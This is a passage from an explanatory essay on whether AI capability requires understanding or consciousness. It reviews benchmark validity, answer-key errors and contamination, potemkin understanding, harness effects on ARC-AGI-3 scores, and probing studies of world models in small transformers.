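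That would be a failure of understanding that extra parameters don't fix, but it is weak evidence that a lack of stakes is the cause. Ishita accepts that newer models may succeed with famous people because their training text contains the fact in both directions, which suggests that the way training stores facts is at least part of the problem. The plateau in models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Ishita also cites, has ended. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Models have therefore become very good at one of Ishita's own examples of reasoning while still having nothing at stake.

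### Does capability need experience?

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. If both claims are true, a truly intelligent machine must be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who denies that understanding requires awareness could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

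Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that a system can understand meaning even if it feels nothing. They describe meaning as a structure of relations between concepts, contexts and possible inferences, and consciousness as one way of gaining access to that structure. Mathematicians invented the concept of a group, for example, but its consequences then followed whether or not anyone was thinking about them. They think a system understands such a structure if it responds correctly to it. They add that people often speak without consciously choosing each word.

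A thought experiment tests this view. Mary, a scientist, learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room, and then sees red for the first time. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say that she gains a new way of accessing something she already understood. Others would say that she learns a new fact, what red looks like. If so, at least some understanding requires experience. This would matter little for capability if Mary could answer every test question about colour before seeing red.

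They also claim support from quantum theory, because word frequencies in both human and machine-written texts fit a formula from quantum physics. This adds little, since by their own account the output of a program that pasted together pieces of existing texts would fit it too, and they say their main argument doesn't depend on it. They grant that one could reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings. That would change how people describe a capable machine without affecting its abilities.

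Another argument for a link between consciousness and capability starts from what consciousness does in humans. In *On the Link Between Conscious Function and General Intelligence in Humans and Machines* (2022), Juliani and colleagues compared three scientific theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that conscious information is what the brain broadcasts to many specialised processes at once. Information generation theory ties consciousness to the ability to represent situations that aren't present, and attention schema theory ties it to the brain's model of its own attention. Each theory connects consciousness to abilities that help with many kinds of tasks, and Juliani and colleagues suggested combining all three in artificial agents to make them more generally intelligent.

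If they are right, capable systems may need something like access consciousness, and the J-space that Anthropic researchers described in 2026 may be an example in a language model. But the benefits come from broadcasting information, imagining situations and monitoring attention, and a system that did all this without feeling anything would presumably benefit just as much.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is doing the right thing, from consciousness, which is having experiences. Because the two go together in humans, people can come to assume that they always do. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, for instance on how a body regulates itself to survive. If so, a computer could become more capable without becoming conscious, and a simple animal might have feelings that no computer has. This theory is much less certain than the distinction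 between intelligence and consciousness, because there is no agreed test for experience in a machine. But the distinction alone is enough to show that a capable system need not be conscious.

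## What can benchmarks show about understanding?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score is evidence of understanding only if a model would be unlikely to get it without understanding. On many benchmarks, however, a model can pass by recalling answers from its training text, or fail because the answer key is wrong. Tests that make recall harder give mixed results. The software around a model can also change its score by tens of percentage points without any change to the model.

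### Does a test measure what its name says?

Psychologists could not check personality tests against personality itself, so they developed the notion of construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this notion to language models by dividing each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if these three fit together. They might not if, for example, the problems come from an exam that bans calculators, because the examiners will have chosen numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and the score won't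 predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter included questions chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these percentages are imprecise. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

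Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These checks matter more as models' scores get closer. If a model gets 80% on a test of 500 questions, the margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that the five best models on SWE-bench, a coding test, were only 1.3 points apart. Comparing models question by question narrows the margin, but a gap that small is still weak evidence that one model is better than another. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

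### Broken questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 to fix faults in an older version, after three experts had reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. Some hidden tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

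The audit found about 82 bad problems, 16% of the whole set, and didn't cover 362 of the set's problems. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

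Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. To find out how common it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. So among the top-scoring models, a higher score could simply mean that a model remembers more of the benchmark.

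OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, and then retracted that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and software engineers found 249 (34.1%). The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix, so a model can pass them without solving the problem.

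FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, records that the June update corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. Physics tests have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade six benchmarks, found flaws in all of them, and concluded that they substantially understate what the best models can do.

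Errors in a benchmark's answer key usually lower scores, and leaked answers raise them. Leaked answers are probably the worse problem for comparing models, because they help only the models that trained on them, while an error in the key penalises every model that solves the problem correctly.

### Altered and unsolved problems

Researchers can separate recall from ability by changing a question so that the remembered answer is wrong. A template can turn a problem about the cost of 12 apples at 3 for a dollar into one about 20 pencils at 4 for a dollar, which changes the answer from 4 dollars to 5. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark built this way, showing that small variations in a problem can cause models to make mistakes. Models also scored significantly lower on newly written problems similar to GSM8K's, and Bean and colleagues think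 contamination is the likely reason.

Even a modest drop can mean a lot of memorisation. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original problems and 70% on altered ones that are just as hard. If it has memorised a random share m of the original answers and solves 70% of the other problems, then

0.8 = m + 0.7 × (1 − m)

and m is one third. However, altered problems may not be equally hard, since larger numbers make the arithmetic more difficult for anyone. And a model that has learned a fixed procedure for one type of problem could handle every version of it without understanding why the procedure works.

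Another approach is to set problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 3%, or about two problems. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Epoch AI notes that every solution came after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models it had evaluated, so a correct proof from one of them can't be a remembered answer, though the model may remember useful techniques. A low score is not evidence that a model lacks understanding, because mathematicians who understood the problems hadn't solved them either.

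*BabyTheorist* (2026) tests whether a model can infer an unfamiliar rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, got 51 to 64% right on the easiest of eight levels, where the pass mark is 80%. In one wrong answer, the model moved an object in the right direction but by the wrong distance. Such errors don't show whether the model inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. A test can distinguish the two only if the model has to state the rule as well as the answer.

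### The potemkin test

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions a teacher could ask about a subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will reveal the mistake.

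The paper defines an interpretation f of a concept as a way of sorting every possible example into valid or invalid, and f* as the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if f* is the only interpretation a human might have that answers all of S correctly. A person who answers all of S correctly has therefore understood the concept. But a model might have an interpretation that no human would, and so answer all of S correctly while making mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only facades.

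"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first had to define each concept, which they did correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

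| Task after a correct definition | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues define the rate for judging examples as double the error rate, so that a rate of 1 means no better than guessing, which gets half of these questions right.

Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had lower potemkin rates on all three tasks than Qwen2-VL, with 72 billion, but only the difference in editing (0.36 against 0.52) is clearly larger than the margin of error. This fits the claim that models of similar size can differ in understanding, though these two also differ in training and in the kinds of input they take.

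*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to any people, so it's unclear how unusual the models' error rates are. The post's author still doubts that people would do as badly. (The post halves the error rates for all three tasks, although the paper describes doubling them only for tasks where a guess is right half the time.) A single correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding. When the researchers also required correct judgements of several examples, the models did only modestly better on further ones. This partly answers the objection about relying on one definition, but it doesn't make up for the missing human comparison.

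A second set of results raises doubts about what the potemkin test measures. Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce an example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query, and called disagreement between the two "incoherence". They also calculated a potemkin rate by having each model answer new questions related to an exam question it had got right, then grade its own answers. The two sets of scores have a correlation of about −0.5, but they should rise together if both measure how well a model grasps concepts. The model o3-mini had one of the lowest incoherence scores, 0.03, but a potemkin rate of 0.66, while GPT-4o had an incoherence score of 0.64 and a potemkin rate of 0.46. Nine models are too few to prove much, but the results don't support the idea that both methods measure the same thing.

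Beger and colleagues ran a similar test on five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each coloured-grid puzzle, a model had to write a program for its rule, judge five examples, create a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21 to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8%.

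Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The models also often gave answers that conflicted with their own program for the rule, even when the program was correct, which is better evidence of a gap in understanding. The puzzles they passed also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but passed only 146 in both.

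The results may understate what these models can do, because Beger and colleagues mostly ran them at low reasoning effort to save money. Again, no group of people took all five tests. For the new puzzles, the team checked only that at least one member other than the puzzle's author could produce the right output. The gap between solving a puzzle and using its rule in other ways persisted in models from 2026, but nobody has measured its size in people.

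### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of skill alone can't measure intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by training it more. A chess program that has played millions of games will beat someone who learned last week, but the beginner may have learned far more from each game. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, measuring a model's intelligence requires knowing both how well it performs and how much prior knowledge and experience it needed to get there, and parameter count measures neither.

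ARC-AGI-1, from the same year, gives the solver only a few examples of each rule. Models now solve nearly all of its puzzles, and some models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, had trained on the public ones. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly a model learns. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces them with turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

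ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this version measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. To set the baseline for each level, the organisers had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished the level. A player who needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience, so the score comes closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles does. In one set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

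In its notes, Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand, and planned sequences such as lengthening one part of a mechanism before shortening another. When it could also run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. The notes and code are better evidence of understanding than the score alone, because they show that the model represented how the parts of the game relate and used that to plan.

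But counting actions in a game leaves out what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition takes into account. Someone who had played thousands of similar games would also need few moves to learn a new one. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

### One model, two scores

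On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same private set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game screen to the model, sends the model's actions back to the game, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can access. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it condenses long histories so the model doesn't have to rely on its notes.

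| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its own best result on the Standard harness by 34 points.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. With retained reasoning and summaries of the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had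 an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

Astra had identical parameters under both harnesses, so the gap of 37 points can't reflect a difference in size or in what the model learned in training. A benchmark score measures a whole system, which includes the model, its harness, its reasoning effort and its budget. The model still matters a great deal. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. But many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the other harness. TNW made this mistake in its own coverage and acknowledged it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

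The better score to use depends on the question. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly even if they could understand the game, so a low score from a system that loses its reasoning is weak evidence against understanding. The only information about the games in the extra memory is what the model has seen and worked out while playing, so the 99.9% seems a fairer measure of what Astra can learn. ARC Prize favours the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same simple interface. That interface isn't entirely neutral, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. A comparison of equally large models would be more informative if it tested each one with both kinds of harness.

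### Is there one general ability behind the scores?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* reports a correlation of 0.886 between scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicts the other. The correlation between the coding test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam was 0.649. These results are consistent with all these tests measuring a single general ability, but they don't prove it.

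Principal component analysis is a standard way to look for one. It combines several scores into a new one, the first component, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Suppose four models take a coding test and a science test:

| Model | Coding | Science | First component | Second component |
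|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | −1.84 | −0.05 |
| B | 40% | 40% | −0.76 | 0.13 |
| C | 60% | 70% | 1.21 | −0.58 |
| D | 80% | 60% | 1.40 | 0.50 |

These numbers come from each score's distance from the test's average, in standard deviations. Model A's distances are −1.34 in coding and −1.26 in science. The first component is the sum of a model's two distances divided by √2, and it measures how good the model is overall. The second is their difference divided by √2, and it measures whether the model is better at coding or science. When two tests have a positive correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation. Here r is 0.85, so it accounts for 92%. For GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, it would account for 94%.

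The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, uses a different method because few models have taken all the same tests. It assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, choosing the values that best fit the available scores with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. In the next example, both tests have a slope of 1, with difficulty 0 for the easy one and 3 for the hard one. The values in brackets are predictions for tests that a model hasn't taken.

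| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 73% | (12%) | 1 |
| F | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| G | (95%) | 50% | 3 |

Models E and G took different tests, and E scored higher on its test than G did on G's. But F took both tests, so its scores show how much harder G's test is and put all three models on one scale. The formula assumes that a single ability exists, so it does not test whether one does.

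Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto related such a general score to training compute in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected benchmark results for about 100 public models instead of training new ones. The first principal component accounted for about 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. Within a family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, so two models trained with equal compute could have different scores. Size doesn't capture this difference, but the analysis doesn't show whether it comes from understanding, better training text or something else.

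Correlated scores can also have a common cause that isn't an ability. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, later models tend to have more compute, better training text and more post-training, which would raise most scores together even if the tests required quite different skills.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Suppose there are 100 small skills that vary independently, and every test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for about 64% of the variation in scores.

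The shared part of the scores may also include things that have little to do with understanding, such as following instructions, giving answers in the right format, recognising that a question comes from a test, or having seen the answers. An ablation can even leave multiple-choice scores largely intact while damaging more demanding abilities. A general factor also depends on which benchmarks go into it. If most of them reward recall, it will largely measure recall, which depends heavily on model size.

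A general factor would be a better candidate for understanding if it predicted which models, given equal compute and the same harness, would do well on altered problems or use a rule correctly in several ways. Even then, two models could get the same score by different methods. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* points out that scores discard most of the evidence about method because they reduce everything a model did during a test to one number.

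## How have researchers looked for understanding inside models?

Researchers have mostly looked for a world model, an internal state that tracks how things are and can support answers to new questions. Someone who has memorised the route to the office and someone with a map of the city in their head can both get to work on an ordinary day, but the person with the map can also get there when a street is closed. To distinguish a world model from memorisation, researchers either examine a network's activations or change the task so that memorised answers no longer help. The most detailed studies use small networks trained on games, routes and orbits, because researchers know the true state exactly in those cases.

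### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like, because a disc may have changed colour several times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Its dimensions imply about 25 million parameters. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, and the network had to predict the next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another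 copy without any games that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, but 25% wrong on the untrained network, so they weren't simply computing the board themselves from traces of the moves.

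Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network stores the board more simply than this suggests. Linear probes read almost every square correctly when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. This also explains why linear probes had failed with black and white. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A linear probe is in effect a single unit, which cannot compute a rule of that form for the same reason that it cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

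To find out whether the network uses its stored board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They gave the network part of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. They chose one disc, for example a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read it as black.
3. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the network otherwise tended to restore the original disc.
4. They compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

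Without the edit, the predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. With it, they averaged 0.12. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have recalled its answers for those boards from similar games, so it must have been using its internal board to choose moves, at least in this small, closed setting.

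### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can lack a coherent map even when nearly all its moves are legal and a probe can read its position. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on the shortest route for each ride, a second on shortest routes under randomly varied traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north".

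All three networks gave valid directions for 96 to 99% of new trips. The first found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two tests that examine sequences of moves, not just the next one.

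The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Since the same continuations are possible from there, the network should accept the same ones after both routes. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network accepted them after the other. A single disagreement counted as a failure.

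The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different situations and looks for continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network's probabilities reflect, and precision is the share of the differences in its probabilities that are real.

| Training routes | Parameters | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
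|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 1.5 billion | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on the last three measures. With a threshold of 0.01% instead of 1%, the random-walk network scored 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, so its map was better than it looks in the table. The other two networks did poorly at every threshold, with recall never above 0.34.

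The detour test doesn't depend on a threshold. At random points, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. With detours at 1% of turns, the shortest-route network completed 69% of trips, down from 99%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly two thirds of trips that long would have had no detour. Apparently, a single detour made it fail most of the time. With detours at 10% of turns, it completed 8% of trips. The random-walk network still completed 97% of trips when half of its turns were detours.

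Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. This map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the strange streets.

### Orbits without Newton's law

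In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions without knowing what caused the motion. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where G is a constant. The force F between two bodies grows with their masses m₁ and m₂ and falls with the square of the distance r between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

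Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then gave it a few examples of a new task and studied how it filled in the rest. They call this method an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another.

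In a simpler example of the probe, an agent moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled sequences. If the network tracks position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place, and often different labels to sequences that end in different places. Over 100 such sets of labels, a transformer whose top predictions were always legal moves scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

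On the planets, the probe again found little sign that the network relied on masses, velocities and relative positions. In the more direct force test, the researchers trained the network further on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a simple formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

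The researchers made the task fair by supplying two true forces for each test orbit, since only the distance changes along an orbit. Without those forces, nobody could calculate the force on a light planet from its path, which is the same whatever the planet's mass. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and still didn't get Newton's law. A better defence of the network than calling the task unfair is that ellipses are enough to predict orbits, without forces. That would make it more like Kepler than Newton, and it did predict orbits that weren't in its training data.

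On the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71), and did worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks tend to group boards by which moves are legal and ignore differences that don't affect the next move. But when the researchers trained both networks to say whether black or white had more discs, the one that had learned the game got 96% right and the other 75%. The network trained on Othello must therefore have held some usable information about the board. The probe uses random labels, which are unnatural to learn, so a low score may not mean that a network lacks a world model.

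### Kinds of mechanism

These results are hard to describe as simply "understanding" or "no understanding". Beckmann and Queloz link each of their three kinds of understanding to a type of internal mechanism.

The mechanism for conceptual understanding is a feature, a direction in activation space that stands for one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge, which showed that the feature influenced the model's output.

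Understanding the state of the world requires connections between features. A layer's weights can link the direction for the bridge to the direction for San Francisco, so that activating the first also activates the second. Training fixes such links, but Othello-GPT updates its representation of the board with every move, which Beckmann and Queloz count as a more dynamic form of the same understanding. Principled understanding relies on a compact circuit, such as the one that uses rotation to do arithmetic in Nanda's network.

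Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate simulation. A program could detect jet streams in the simulation's numbers, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. They reply that the network stores the board in a simple, linear form, and that editing this stored board changes the network's moves. The second point seems weaker than they suggest, because editing a jet stream would also change the weather that the simulation predicts. This kind of understanding requires an internal state that affects the output, but it probably also requires the network to use that state to deal with new questions.

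A different objection is that models mix principled mechanisms with shallow ones. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are left. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found a network trained on Othello used a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules rather than a single method. They also cite a similar finding about arithmetic.

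Beckmann and Queloz accept that models contain this mixture and consider it a main difference between machine and human understanding. They propose asking which mechanism a model uses for a particular task, instead of whether the model understands in general. This seems right, but it makes understanding harder to establish, because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, and the mechanism may change when the task does. People use rules of thumb too, but when a rule fails, someone who knows a city can usually fall back on their map of it, which the shortest-route network couldn't do.

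### Did larger models have better maps?

None of these experiments was designed to measure the effect of size. The Othello-GPT and orbit experiments each used one model size. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues trained networks with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters on each set of routes, but reported results only for the one that predicted new routes better, which for the shortest routes was the smaller network.

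The taxi results allow a comparison at equal size. One network trained on varied traffic and another on random walks. Both had 1.5 billion parameters and gave valid directions on ordinary trips, but only the random-walk network coped with detours. More training compute doesn't explain the difference, because that network processed about 4.7 billion tokens while the other made five passes over 1.7 billion. The random walks did contain more distinct routes and more of the wandering that a detour requires, so that practice may have helped directly rather than by improving the network's map.

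Othello provides a similar comparison. Li and colleagues also trained a version of their network on about 112,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones. On the tests from the taxi study, the championship network scored 0.00 for compression and the random-game network scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games legally, while the random-game network completed 97%. Networks of equal size can therefore differ greatly in the coherence of their world models, and the difference matters when conditions change. However, the random-game network also had more training data, so these results don't separate the effect of a better world model from the effect of more data.

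The shape of a network can also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with a network of 48 narrow layers, which had nearly the same number of parameters as Vafa's smaller network of 12 wider layers. Adding layers improved performance substantially, while widening them hardly helped. Tracking a position takes many steps, and more layers allow more steps. Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape barely affects loss on ordinary text, so loss may be a poor guide to this ability. On the five-position line, an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running state with each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92, well above the transformer. The two networks' dimensions imply about 9 million parameters for the LSTM and 85 million for the transformer.

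For language models, the taxi study has a small comparison across sizes. The researchers gave models statements about where three people were sitting. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. These are some of the results:

| Model | Parameters | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
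|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 | 70 billion | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
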